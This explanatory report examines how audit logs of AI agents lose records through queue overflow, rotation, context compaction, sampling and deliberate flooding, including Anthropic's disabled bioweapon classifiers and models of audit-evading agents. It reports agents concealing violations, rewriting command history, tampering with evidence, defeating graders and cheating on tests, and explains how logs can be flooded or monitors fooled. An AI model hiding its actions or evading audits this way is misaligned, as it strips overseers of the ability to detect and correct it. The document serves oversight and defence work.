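The kernel puts its audit records in a queue, and a background program called auditd writes them to disk. The kernel's built-in limit for the queue is 64 records, though many Linux distributions raise it to 8,192. One command typically produces five or six records, because the kernel creates separate records for the command, its arguments and the files involved. A 64-record queue can hold the records of about a dozen commands, and an 8,192-record queue those of roughly 1,400. An agent that compiles a large program can start that many commands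 in less than a minute.

When the queue is full, the kernel first makes the program that triggered the record wait, for up to 60 seconds by default. This often prevents a loss, but the machine may appear to freeze. If there is still no room, the kernel discards the record. Depending on how the administrator has configured it, the kernel then does nothing more, prints a warning in the system's general log (the default), or halts the machine. The manual suggests halting for secure environments, where an unrecorded action would be worse than an outage.

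The kernel also counts the records it discards, and an administrator can read the count with a single command. Few logging systems offer such direct evidence of loss. But the count doesn't show when records were discarded or what they contained, and it returns to zero when the machine restarts, so rebooting a misbehaving server before reading it destroys the only evidence of how many records are missing. OpenSearch advises engineers to watch a similar count of dropped spans in the Collector, but that count omits spans that the agent program discarded before they reached the Collector.

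### Rotation by size

Records that reach the disk can still disappear within minutes. With its usual settings, auditd closes a log file when it reaches 8 megabytes and keeps five files, for a total of 40 megabytes. If the records of one command take up about a kilobyte, the log holds records of about 40,000 commands. A coding agent whose builds start 50 commands a second would overwrite the entire log in a little over 13 minutes. On a quiet machine, the same settings might preserve several months of records.

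A company may have a policy of keeping audit records for 180 days and not realise that a size limit on one server prevents this. If the disk fills up before rotation frees any space, auditd usually stops writing records while the machine keeps running, unless the administrator has chosen otherwise.

Kubernetes, the most common software for running large numbers of containers, has a similar limit. It keeps up to five log files of about 10 megabytes each per container. Its standard command for reading logs returns only the newest file, so an engineer can think that up to 40 megabytes of older logs are lost when they are still on the server. When Kubernetes removes the container's group from the server, it deletes the files too. Companies often start a new container for each agent task and remove it at the end, so the local logs may be gone if someone notices a problem the next day.

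How much rotation matters for an agent depends on what the agent logs. In the earlier storage example of 200 calls, each adding 5,000 tokens, a 50-megabyte limit would keep only the last dozen or so full inputs. Little of the text would be missing, because the last input repeats nearly all of it. But if the agent shortens its context, later inputs no longer repeat the text it removed, and rotation can delete the only copies.

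### Agents that summarise their own history

Agent programs replace old messages with a summary, usually written by the model itself, before a long session outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once). Developers call this compaction. If the program saves only the final context, an investigator sees the last summary and the messages after it, but not what the model was reading when it made its earlier decisions.

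Suppose the program in the storage example compacts the context whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens, and each summary is 5,000 tokens. The first compaction comes after call 32 and the others follow at intervals of 31 calls, with the sixth and last after call 187. The final context contains the sixth summary and the 65,000 tokens from the last 13 calls, so only 6.5 per cent of the session's million tokens remain in their original words. The model writes each summary after the first partly from the previous one, so an early mistake can persist through all of them.

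A summary can also hide where an instruction came from. If an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send a file to an outside address, the summary might list "send the file" among the remaining tasks. By the end of the session, the page is no longer in the context, and the task looks like part of the user's request. An investigator who has only the final context would have no reason to look for an attacker.

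A log can also contain material that the model didn't have when it wrote a given reply. Anthropic's API has a feature that removes old tool results from a prompt after the customer's software has sent it, but the customer's copy of the conversation still includes them. The API's reply includes the number of results removed, which an investigator needs to work out what the model had in front of it. OpenAI offers a compaction feature that returns the shortened context in encrypted form, so the customer can't read it.

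In this case, preventing the loss takes little work or storage. The program already has to send the full context to the model to get a summary, so it can save a copy before replacing the context. In the example, the six inputs and the final context contain the entire session and total about 1.03 million tokens, or 4.1 megabytes.

### Eleven months without flags at Anthropic

The largest known gap of this kind at an AI company came from a single setting. Anthropic uses human feedback platforms, where people employed by outside vendors talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with blocking classifiers, which are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers covered none of the traffic on the feedback platforms.

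The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use. The flag switched off the blocking, and it also switched off the recording of anything the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic said this traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

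Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. It concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

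The platforms would have looked safe to anyone who relied on the flags. A log of flagged conversations is empty if nobody asks about weapons or if the software has stopped writing to it. Anthropic was paying some of the contractors to ask dangerous questions, and a platform full of red-teamers that never sets off a classifier almost certainly has a fault. A simple alert for "no flags this week" might have exposed the problem within days.

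Anthropic could reconstruct much of what it had missed because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent on the platforms in those months to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

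Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and a person trying to build a weapon would probably need help many times over several weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is sceptical of that argument in general, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. He still accepts the company's rating of the overall biological risk as low.

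The review is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Staff read a random sample of 30 of the 378 and found nothing, but there could still be as many as about 35 bad transcripts in the whole group. Anthropic had also named red-teaming as a role an attacker could use to get in. An attacker's questions would look like those of other red-teamers, because the job was to ask for dangerous information, so even reading all 378 transcripts might not have revealed one. The review also depended on Sonnet 5, and staff did not read conversations that it classified as harmless.

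Even so, the transcripts allowed a limited answer, and without them there would have been none. If Anthropic had kept them for only 30 days, as it normally does with API traffic, a review at the end of April 2026 would have covered about one month of the eleven, or some 12 million of the 133 million exchanges if they were spread evenly. Anthropic probably kept the rest for their commercial value, since it collects these conversations to train models. A company could not count on having ordinary customers' chats for the same reason.

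A late review also can't fully replace the missing flags. A flag recorded in June 2025 could have led someone to question a contractor or close an account that week. By spring 2026, the models had already answered, and staff could only find out what people had asked them up to eleven months earlier.

Since the discovery, Anthropic considers it more likely that it has other undetected gaps of this sort, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry, and says such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. In another case he describes from the same document, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

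The gap had already distorted Anthropic's first risk report, issued in February 2026, which rated the risk from its models' help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as very low. By then, the classifiers had been off on the platforms for about nine months, and Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in the report. In August, it raised the February rating to low.

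## What does sampling miss?

Most of the losses described so far are accidental, but engineers also leave records out on purpose when they sample to reduce monitoring bills. OpenTelemetry's library keeps every trace by default, according to *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from the monitoring company Uptrace. For most applications, the guide suggests starting by keeping a fixed percentage of traces, and its example keeps 10 per cent.

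OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* recommends considering sampling for systems that produce at least 1,000 traces a second or whose traces are mostly healthy and similar. It warns that sampling may not suit a system that produces only tens of small traces a second, or one whose operator is legally barred from dropping data. The company in the earlier storage example runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, or about one every nine seconds. Each session is far bigger than an ordinary web request, but the number of sessions alone gives the company little reason to sample.

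### Three ways to choose what to keep

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. The software usually treats the trace's identifier as a random number and keeps the trace if the number falls below a cutoff, so separate programs reach the same decision without communicating. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, the OpenTelemetry library never creates the spans it decides not to sample. Head sampling therefore takes almost no computing resources, but an investigator can't recover the missing spans from a queue or a cache. The decision also doesn't depend on what happens in the session, so the software is as likely to drop a session in which an agent deletes a database as one in which the agent looks up the weather.

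Tail sampling waits until all or most of a trace's spans have arrived before deciding whether to keep the trace. The software can then follow rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. It has to hold all the spans until it decides, which OpenTelemetry warns can require dozens or even hundreds of machines. If traffic exceeds their capacity, the software may have to switch to a cruder method, so it may stop following the rules when the system is busiest.

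The usual rules suit web services, where problems tend to cause errors or delays, but an agent can email a private file to a stranger quickly and without any error. The sampling decision can also come too early. By default, the Collector's tail-sampling component decides whether to keep a trace 30 seconds after its first span arrives. That is long enough for a web request, but an agent may work for hours. If its first error comes after 20 minutes, the component may already have decided to drop the trace.

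A company can also run a classifier over every session and store only the sessions it flags. Providers do something similar when they delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep flagged ones longer.

| Design | When the software decides | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling | At the start | Almost none | A random share of sessions, harmful or not |
| Tail sampling | After the end | Holding every span until then | Sessions that match none of the rules |
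| Flagged only | After the classifier has run | Running the classifier on everything | Sessions the classifier wrongly passed |

### The chance of keeping a bad session

Suppose software keeps each session independently with probability *s*, and *k* sessions contain the behaviour an investigator is looking for. The software drops each of these sessions with probability 1 − *s* and all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so it keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

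| Sampling rate | Chance of keeping at least one of 5 | At least one of 50 | Bad sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 50% | 96.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the sampling rate, so a company that samples 1 per cent of its sessions can't count on having an example of a problem until it has happened about 300 times.

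Anthropic found four serious incidents among its 481 million transcripts. If it had stored a random 1 per cent of them, the chance of keeping at least one of the four would have been 3.9 per cent. With a 10 per cent sample, the chance would have been 34 per cent.

Sampling works better for large incidents. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a 1 per cent sample would almost certainly have contained some of their transcripts, most likely about seven. But tracing a message from its writer to its reader, as METR's researchers did, requires both agents' transcripts. At a sampling rate of *s*, the probability of keeping both is *s*², which is one in 100 at 10 per cent and one in 10,000 at 1 per cent.

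### Rates and single events

OpenTelemetry says that in high-volume systems a sample of 1 per cent or less often represents the other 99 per cent very accurately. This is true of averages and proportions. Suppose agents ignore an instruction in 2 per cent of a million sessions. A 1 per cent sample contains 10,000 sessions, about 200 of which show the behaviour. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, which is as precise as a product team would usually need.

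If a customer's agent sent money to the wrong account, the chance that the company has that session is 1 per cent, however many other sessions it has stored. Grafana's *Sampling* similarly notes that sampled data gives an incomplete picture of a system but is useful for measuring its overall performance.

Small samples helped METR's researchers too. One agent had become the main organiser of the message board at OpenAI, and MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that nine of thirty randomly chosen transcripts came from agents whose work derived from the organiser's. With only thirty transcripts, the share among all the agents could be from about 15 to 49 per cent. That is enough to conclude that the organiser had wide influence, but the researchers needed the organiser's own transcript to learn how it had divided up the work.

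If a company samples 1 per cent of its sessions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident only that there were fewer than 299 bad sessions. Even this assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being sampled. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) prove in *Blindfold* that an estimate from random audits is reliable for every possible agent only if the agent can't tell before it acts whether it will be audited.

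### Sampling records instead of sessions

Some logging software decides separately whether to keep each record. Suppose an investigator needs six records from one session to follow an incident, from the user's request through a web page and several tool calls to a final email. If the software has a 10 per cent chance of keeping each record, the chance that all six survive is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If it samples whole sessions at the same rate, it stores the same volume of data on average, and the chance that all six survive is one in ten.

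Record sampling's one advantage is that it keeps at least one of the six records 47 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for session sampling. This can help if any one of the records would reveal the problem, as a call to a forbidden address might. However, in about three quarters of the cases where record sampling keeps any of the six, it keeps only one, so an investigator might have the email but not the request that led to it.

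Sampling can also leave a trace incomplete when several programs handle one job. If two programs each keep 10 per cent of their spans and choose independently, they will keep both halves of a trace only 1 per cent of the time. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* therefore recommends that each program follow the sampling decision of the program that called it.

This keeps a single trace together, but an agent program may start a new trace for every message from the user. Each message then gets its own identifier and random decision, and a six-message conversation again has only a one-in-a-million chance of being kept whole. Engineers can prevent this by basing the decision on an identifier for the whole session.

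### What a later detector can't find

Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful and a classifier flags 60 of them. The company stores the flagged sessions and deletes the rest. A year later it buys a better classifier, which would find 90 of the 100 if the company had kept every session. The new classifier can find at most 60, because the other 40 were deleted and no future method can find them.

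The company can't learn from its store how many harmful sessions the old classifier missed, because every harmful session in the store is one the classifier caught. If it calculates the classifier's success rate from these records, it will get 100 per cent instead of 60. Staff can read the flagged sessions to measure only how often the classifier flagged something harmless.

Anthropic's monitor caught far more when Anthropic reran it on Mythos 5's actions without the model's written reasoning. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the actions that the monitor passed the first time. It could also review its contractors' chats after eleven months without flags only because it had kept the unflagged chats.

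*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured what an audit misses when a filter first selects the actions to examine. In the full audit, a language model examined every action in 149 test runs, 81 of them unsafe. In the filtered audit, it examined only the actions that had triggered the filter. The full audit detected 81.5 per cent of the unsafe runs, while the tuned version of the filtered audit detected 72.8 per cent and used 69 per cent fewer tokens. The full audit detected ten unsafe runs that the filtered audit missed, and the totals imply that the filtered audit detected three that the full audit missed. The two audits could be compared because the filter limited only what the model read, and all the runs still existed. A company that used the same filter to choose what to store would have permanently lost those ten runs.

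The filter version wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of the safe runs, half the rate of the full audit. More than half the test runs were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal traffic. If the same rates held in a million sessions with 100 unsafe ones, the system would flag about 73 unsafe sessions and 59,000 safe ones. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a study of regulators that use AI to monitor companies, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude that the false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate when there are too few people to review the flagged cases.

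One remedy is to keep a random share of the sessions that the classifier passes. In the example with 40 missed sessions, keeping 1 per cent gives a 33 per cent chance of retaining at least one, and keeping 10 per cent gives a 98.5 per cent chance. The company can then estimate how much its classifier misses, though it still loses most of the sessions.

Sampling should be random and, in particular, should not depend on what the agent says about itself. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes games where models reported which factors had influenced an answer. When the chance of an audit depended on the report, the models left out more of the factors that had mattered. Auditing at a rate independent of the report reduced these omissions. The effect was strong when the researchers spelled out the incentive and weaker when the models had to learn it over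 repeated rounds.

### Storing everything and sampling the review

A company can also store every session and sample only what it reads. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes this for trading agents. Ordinary software keeps the decision records and compares the agent's books with the broker's. A second AI system picks out cases and drafts findings, which a person signs off. This system is built on a different family of models and cannot change the records. If it overlooks a trade, the record is still there for the next audit.

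Reading transcripts costs much more than storing them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR's team had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Even if the 1,300 transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, they would take up only 52 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $1.20 a month at the price used earlier, while the analysis cost about $400,000.

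A company that uses a language model to decide which sessions to delete may spend more on the decision than it saves on storage. The full audit in the filter experiment used 47,800 tokens per run. At ten cents per million tokens, that costs about half a cent, nearly ten times the cost of storing a million-token session for 180 days. Privacy is therefore a better reason than saving money for keeping only flagged sessions.

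Reviewers with a full store of logs can change their minds about what to look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends combining random samples with deliberate ones, such as runs that hit tool errors and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. A tail-sampling rule could select some of these runs, but only if an engineer had thought of the rule before they took place.

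### More audits and better hiding

If the agent can respond to being audited, the sampling rate affects its behaviour as well as what investigators see. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into hiding a violation. It might rewrite its command history or work through a part of the system with fewer logs. The provider commits in advance to random audits and sets the penalty, which is part of the agent's training objective. Agents differ in how much they gain from a violation, and each chooses whatever benefits it most, given the odds of an audit.

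Gans and Holden find that more auditing deters some violations, but the agents that still break the rules hide more. The probability of catching a remaining violator can therefore fall as audits become more frequent. The harm that each one does to outsiders can also rise.

In a made-up example with this structure, 100 agents have gains from a violation spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. An audit always detects an unhidden violation, and the penalty is 50 points. Hiding a violation takes an agent 2 points of effort and lowers the chance that an audit detects it to 40 per cent.

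| | Audits of 5% | Audits of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of violating openly | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Expected cost of violating and hiding | 3 points | 4 points |
| Agents that violate | 75, all openly | 60, all hiding |
| Catch rate | 5% | 4% |
| Violators caught, on average | 3.75 | 2.4 |

When the provider doubles the audit rate, violations fall by 20 per cent but the number it catches falls by 36 per cent. If the provider judges progress by the number caught, it will overestimate how much the policy reduced violations.

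In the model, the provider can still deter every agent. For each way of hiding a violation, the provider divides the largest net gain by the chance that an audit exposes the violation. It then divides the largest of these results by the penalty to get the audit rate it needs. For example, an agent that gains 10 points from a violation and loses 2 by hiding it has a net gain of 8. If an audit has a 0.4 chance of exposing the violation, the result is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. If that is the largest result, the provider must audit 40 per cent of sessions when the penalty is 50 points, but only 0.4 per cent when it is 5,000.

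Gans and Holden show that rare audits of this kind work under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If the agent in the example could erase all the evidence by giving up 2 points, any violation worth more than 2 points would still benefit the agent, whatever the penalty or audit rate. The provider would then need to protect its records better or make violations less attractive, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task properly.

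If a log stores only a sample of sessions, auditors can't review any sessions outside that sample. Head sampling also chooses which sessions to store before the agent acts, so the agent could learn the choice and adjust its behavior. If the company stores every session, it can randomly choose which ones to audit afterwards, when it is too late for the agent to adjust.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July incident at OpenAI. The agents expected a check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability and tried to defeat it, but OpenAI's grader made no such check. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, and stopping earned nothing, so they had nothing to lose by an unauthorised attempt. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence of the main violation, but the evidence survived them. Gans and Holden conclude that the failures were a penalty that was too small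 and a grader that OpenAI had fixed in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to learn how the grader worked.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another model of the incident, also finds that a more credible check on evidence strengthens the incentive to tamper with that evidence, and likewise does not treat this as a reason to stop auditing. But both models are theoretical. In *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that Gans and Holden's result is a prediction and that they did not test their proposed controls in a working company network. The agent in their model understands the audit odds correctly and weighs them against its gains, while a real model may do neither. Gans and Holden also acknowledge that a penalty written into the training objective may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may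 give up nothing by hiding if it uses the provider's computers to hide.

A company could test whether concealed cheating is increasing by running a second monitor over a random sample of sessions. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models a developer that penalises the cheating its training monitor detects, which can lead concealed cheating to overtake open cheating. The second monitor must play no part in training and must be better than the training monitor at spotting concealment. If it increasingly flags sessions that the training monitor passed, concealment is probably spreading. In one numerical example, concealed cheating overtakes open cheating 5.0 time units after the penalty begins. An audit of 200 sessions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the concealment after 4.6 units, and an audit of 500 has the same chance after 3.1. The sample must include sessions that the training monitor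 passed, which a store that keeps only flagged sessions would have deleted.

Experiments show that how often a model cheats and how often it hides the cheating can vary separately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen, cheated about equally often on tasks that rewarded passing tests. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between the tests and the specification in 84 per cent of its cheating episodes, while a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, never did. Adding one sentence that stated the rule stopped the cheating in every model, which suggests that a clearer instruction would prevent some violations more effectively than a higher audit rate.

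## Can a log be flooded on purpose?

In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits deter an agent only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it. An attacker who can't delete a record may still get rid of it by making the system produce enormous numbers of other records. Researchers have demonstrated this on ordinary servers and have tested AI agents' logs against forged, omitted and overwritten records, but apparently nobody has published a test that deliberately floods an agent's log.

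### What an attacker gains

If the queue in front of a log is full, the software discards records. To hide an action this way, an attacker has to keep the queue full during that action, so the flood and the hidden action happen at nearly the same time.

Rotation gives the attacker more time, because a flood hours after the act can still overwrite the record of it if nobody has copied the log first. In the earlier example, a coding agent's builds overwrote auditd's whole log in about 13 minutes, and a deliberate flood could do it faster.

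A flood can also make logging so expensive that the operator cuts back on it. A program that writes 10 megabytes of text a second adds about 26 terabytes a month. At the 50 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier for a monitoring service, that costs about $13,000 a month, compared with $600 for the compact records of 10,000 agent sessions a day. An operator who responds by sampling or by turning off detailed logs loses evidence about every user. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents' records contain identifiers, fingerprints and pointers to the text instead of the text, because full logging of long runs is expensive. This reduces the monitoring bill, but the operator still has to store the text somewhere.

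Finally, an attacker can leave the record in place and bury it in false alarms. Suppose reviewers can read 200 alerts a day and normally receive 100, so they read them all. If an attacker triggers another 9,900 alerts and the reviewers choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance that day of reading the one that matters. They may find it later if the log is kept long enough.

Using AI to read the alerts increases capacity but creates another weakness, because outsiders can often influence what a log contains. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading entries in monitoring data. Agents that read these entries then compromised the systems they managed. A filter that cleaned the data blocked these attacks. The attacks relied on deceptive records rather than a large volume of them, but an attacker could combine the two.

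### The super-producer study

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied floods on ordinary Linux servers. The tools they tested record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another machine. A kernel module captures every application's calls, and one central program, the collector, processes them. The collector treats records from all applications alike, so one very busy program, which Jiang and colleagues call a super producer, can use up the collector's whole capacity.

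The attack requires no administrator rights. Suppose a server hosts two applications that belong to different customers. The attacker sends the first application enough demanding requests to turn it into a super producer, without breaking into it. The collector falls behind and discards records from both applications. The attacker then breaks into the second application, and the collector discards the records of the break-in.

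Jiang and colleagues tried this 120 times against each tool, with a social networking site as the busy application. They counted an attempt as successful if the tool recorded nothing about the attacker's connection to the second application. They then repeated the attempts with a fixed limit on each application's processor time, a common way to stop one customer from affecting another. The limits made almost no difference, because the busy application stayed within its share while the collector did the extra work.

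The table also shows how many records each tool dropped in a separate test on virtual machines, where a script produced records as fast as it could.

| Tool | Dropped, 1 processor core | Dropped, 32 cores | Successful attacks out of 120 | With processor limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% | 98.5% | 120 | 115 |
| LTTng | 0% | 71.9% | 107 | 107 |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | 120 | 120 |
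| NoDrop (their own design) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Sysdig did worse on the larger machine because 32 cores were producing records and its collector still ran on only one.

A collector can avoid dropping records if it takes as much processor time as it needs, but then a flood slows the whole server. Jiang and colleagues built two versions of Sysdig designed to keep every record. With processor limits in place and no auditing, the busy application did not affect its neighbour. The neighbour lost up to 55.6 per cent of its performance with one version running and up to 83.7 per cent with the other. An attacker can therefore use a flood to hide an intrusion or cripple a service, depending on how the operator has set up the collector.

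Several obvious remedies failed. Jiang and colleagues enlarged the buffers to 768 megabytes per core, the most the machines could take without crashing, and Sysdig still dropped 86 per cent of records on the 32-core virtual machine. As in the earlier overflow calculation, larger buffers only delayed the loss. Removing redundant records was too slow, because the method they tried could process 2,000 records a second on each core, while a super producer could easily generate 100,000. They also argue against a fixed limit on how fast a program may produce records, because normal rates vary widely and an attacker can spread the work over several programs.

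NoDrop gives each thread, a sequence of instructions within a program, its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to stop its normal work and use its own share of processor time to process its records. A program that produces a flood of records therefore slows itself down and can't push out other programs' records. In the tests, three common applications ran 4.0 per cent slower on average with NoDrop, however busy the super producer was.

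Across a wider set of applications, NoDrop's average overhead was 6.58 per cent compared with Linux without auditing, slightly lower than Sysdig's. The overhead was much higher in some cases. A simulated mail server on 32 cores took about a third longer per transaction under NoDrop while a super producer was running, compared with about 6 per cent longer under Sysdig. NoDrop also truncates large values, such as the contents of a file that a program reads, to 80 bytes.

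### Faster collectors

Later studies on ordinary computers confirmed that heavy loads overwhelm many audit tools, and showed that better engineering can prevent most of the loss. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, described a collector with separate buffers for each processor core, compact records and priority for the most important system calls. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) compared eAudit with their own system, Nitro, which signs its records. In seven stress tests, eAudit lost between 0 and 4.9 per cent of log data and Nitro between 0 and 2.2 per cent. QuickLog2, an older system that signs its records, lost between 31 and 98 per cent.

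Unlike NoDrop, Nitro doesn't guarantee zero loss, but its average overhead was less than a tenth of NoDrop's. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a small loss helps an attacker. Zhao and colleagues tested tamper detection with a published attack that makes 25 relevant system calls. If a logger loses 98 per cent of records at random, all 25 disappear 60 per cent of the time. If it loses 2.2 per cent, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one is missing but practically no chance that all of them are. Real losses come in bursts, so an attacker who can predict the bursts will have a better chance of hiding the calls than these figures suggest.

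Zhao and colleagues also added signatures to eAudit without redesigning it. The signatures made the surviving records more trustworthy, but the extra work raised eAudit's losses in the hardest test from 4.9 to 52.1 per cent.

### Overload without an attacker

Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested five audit systems without an attacker. The workloads were 50,000 web connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 runs of a trivial command. Four of the systems, which build a graph of how programs and files affected one another, lost between 90 and 100 per cent of records in most workloads. eAudit, which only writes a stream of events, lost none. CamFlow, one of the four, lost about 95 per cent in two of the three workloads, although Jiang and colleagues class it as giving priority to keeping every record. An operator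 should test a tool under load before relying on its stated design.

Even one program doing its normal job can overflow an audit log. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes a drone's control software running at 100 to 400 cycles a second. Linux Audit lost records at every speed above 100, even with a queue of 50,000.

AI agents can create similar loads. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) estimates that a company with 50 agents can generate more than 10,000 interactions between agents an hour, but that is only about three a second, which an ordinary queue can easily handle. Tool use adds more. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* notes that one agent may generate dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of others are running. If 300 agents each produce 24 records in six seconds, together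 they produce 1,200 a second, enough to fill a queue of 2,048 in under two seconds if its outgoing connection fails.

The largest log volumes come from the programs that agents start. A single tool call to build a piece of software may lead to millions of system calls. Many agents also tend to be busy at once, because a scheduler starts them together or they all retry when a shared service fails. In July 2026, traffic from agents at OpenAI brought down the package server they were using. The outage shows that agents can overload shared infrastructure while pursuing something else, although the server wasn't a log. Investigators who find a flood and a gap in the records therefore can't assume that anyone caused them on purpose.

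### Quotas, reserved space and slowing the producer

Separate quotas stop one source from using all the capacity. Suppose 100 agents share a collector that can store 1,000 records a second. Ninety-nine of them produce two records a second each, and one produces 50,000. If the collector accepts records at random, it stores only about 2 per cent of each agent's records. If each agent has a quota of ten records a second, the other 99 lose nothing.

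The remaining agent keeps only one record in 5,000, and that agent may be the one investigators want to know about. In the super-producer study, the attacker flooded the log through one application to hide what happened in another, so separating the two applications was enough. But an agent that floods its own log to hide its actions would benefit from a quota that discards the excess.

Slowing the producer solves this. If the agent in the example can't act again until the collector has stored the record of its last action, it can act only ten times a second and the log contains everything it did. NoDrop does this for threads, and OpenTelemetry's Go library can make a program wait in a similar way. The delay should usually be tolerable for tool calls, because a model often takes several seconds to decide what to do next. In Pathak and Jain's system, the median time from the end of an operation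 to the system's response was 127 milliseconds. But a pause between tool calls doesn't limit the programs that a tool call starts, so the operating system has to slow those separately.

Each source also needs its own queue. One of the modified versions of Sysdig made programs wait when a buffer was full, but a single collector still served all of them. This version reduced the neighbouring application's performance by 83.7 per cent.

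Quotas depend on knowing who produced a record. *AUDITA* (2026) notes that the standard monitoring formats for agents have no field that ties a span to a signed identity, so a program may be able to send records under another agent's name and use up that agent's quota. Creating new identities can be just as effective, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists the creation of many agents to exhaust storage and bandwidth as a threat. If an attacker added 9,900 agents to the example and the collector divided its capacity equally, each agent could store one record every ten seconds, and the honest agents would lose 95 per cent of their records. It is safer to assign the quota to a customer or employee and make all their agents, including subagents, share it.

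An operator can also reserve part of the queue for critical records, such as payments, changes to permissions and outgoing messages. Routine records then can't push them out, and the reserved part can be small because critical actions are rarer. eAudit's priorities work on the same principle. But someone has to decide in advance what is critical, and a file read that looks routine may be the first step of a theft. The method also works only if an attacker can't easily produce critical records. If every refused request for permission counts as critical, an agent can fill the reserved space by repeatedly asking for something it can't have.

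### Distant storage and alarms

Storage beyond the attacker's reach protects records that have already arrived. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) gives remote servers and write-once drives as examples. Pirch and colleagues found that most AI agents instead keep a simple log file that the agents' own tools and add-ons can overwrite. They tested four popular agents by sending them messages as an outside user would, and tampered with the log files of three. They recommend letting only the agent's core software write to the log, and letting it add entries but not change old ones.

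A remote copy also defeats a flood aimed at rotation, if the copy leaves the machine before rotation deletes the local file. It doesn't help with records that the collector dropped before sending. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) studied systems designed to protect logs from an attacker who takes over the operating system. They found that these systems processed events too slowly to produce entries for the vast majority of attack events.

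Floods are easy to notice, so an alarm on log volume can catch them early. In the super-producer experiments, the attacker waited three to five minutes to make sure the collector was overloaded before breaking into the second application. An alarm that stopped the busy application within two minutes would have kept the attacker from hiding that break-in.

Choosing the threshold is harder with agents, because they often work in bursts. Pathak and Jain first tried to detect missing records with a threshold on the number of events, but it caught only 71 per cent of the omissions. Many agents had irregular but legitimate patterns that the threshold couldn't distinguish from a problem. A threshold for floods would probably have the same difficulty. An alarm on the number of discarded records avoids this difficulty, since a system that is working properly should discard none, however busy it is.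 The alarm needs its own route to the operator, or it may get stuck in the full queue. Even then, it will show only that something is missing. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists this limitation among its threats.

### Should the system stop when logging fails?

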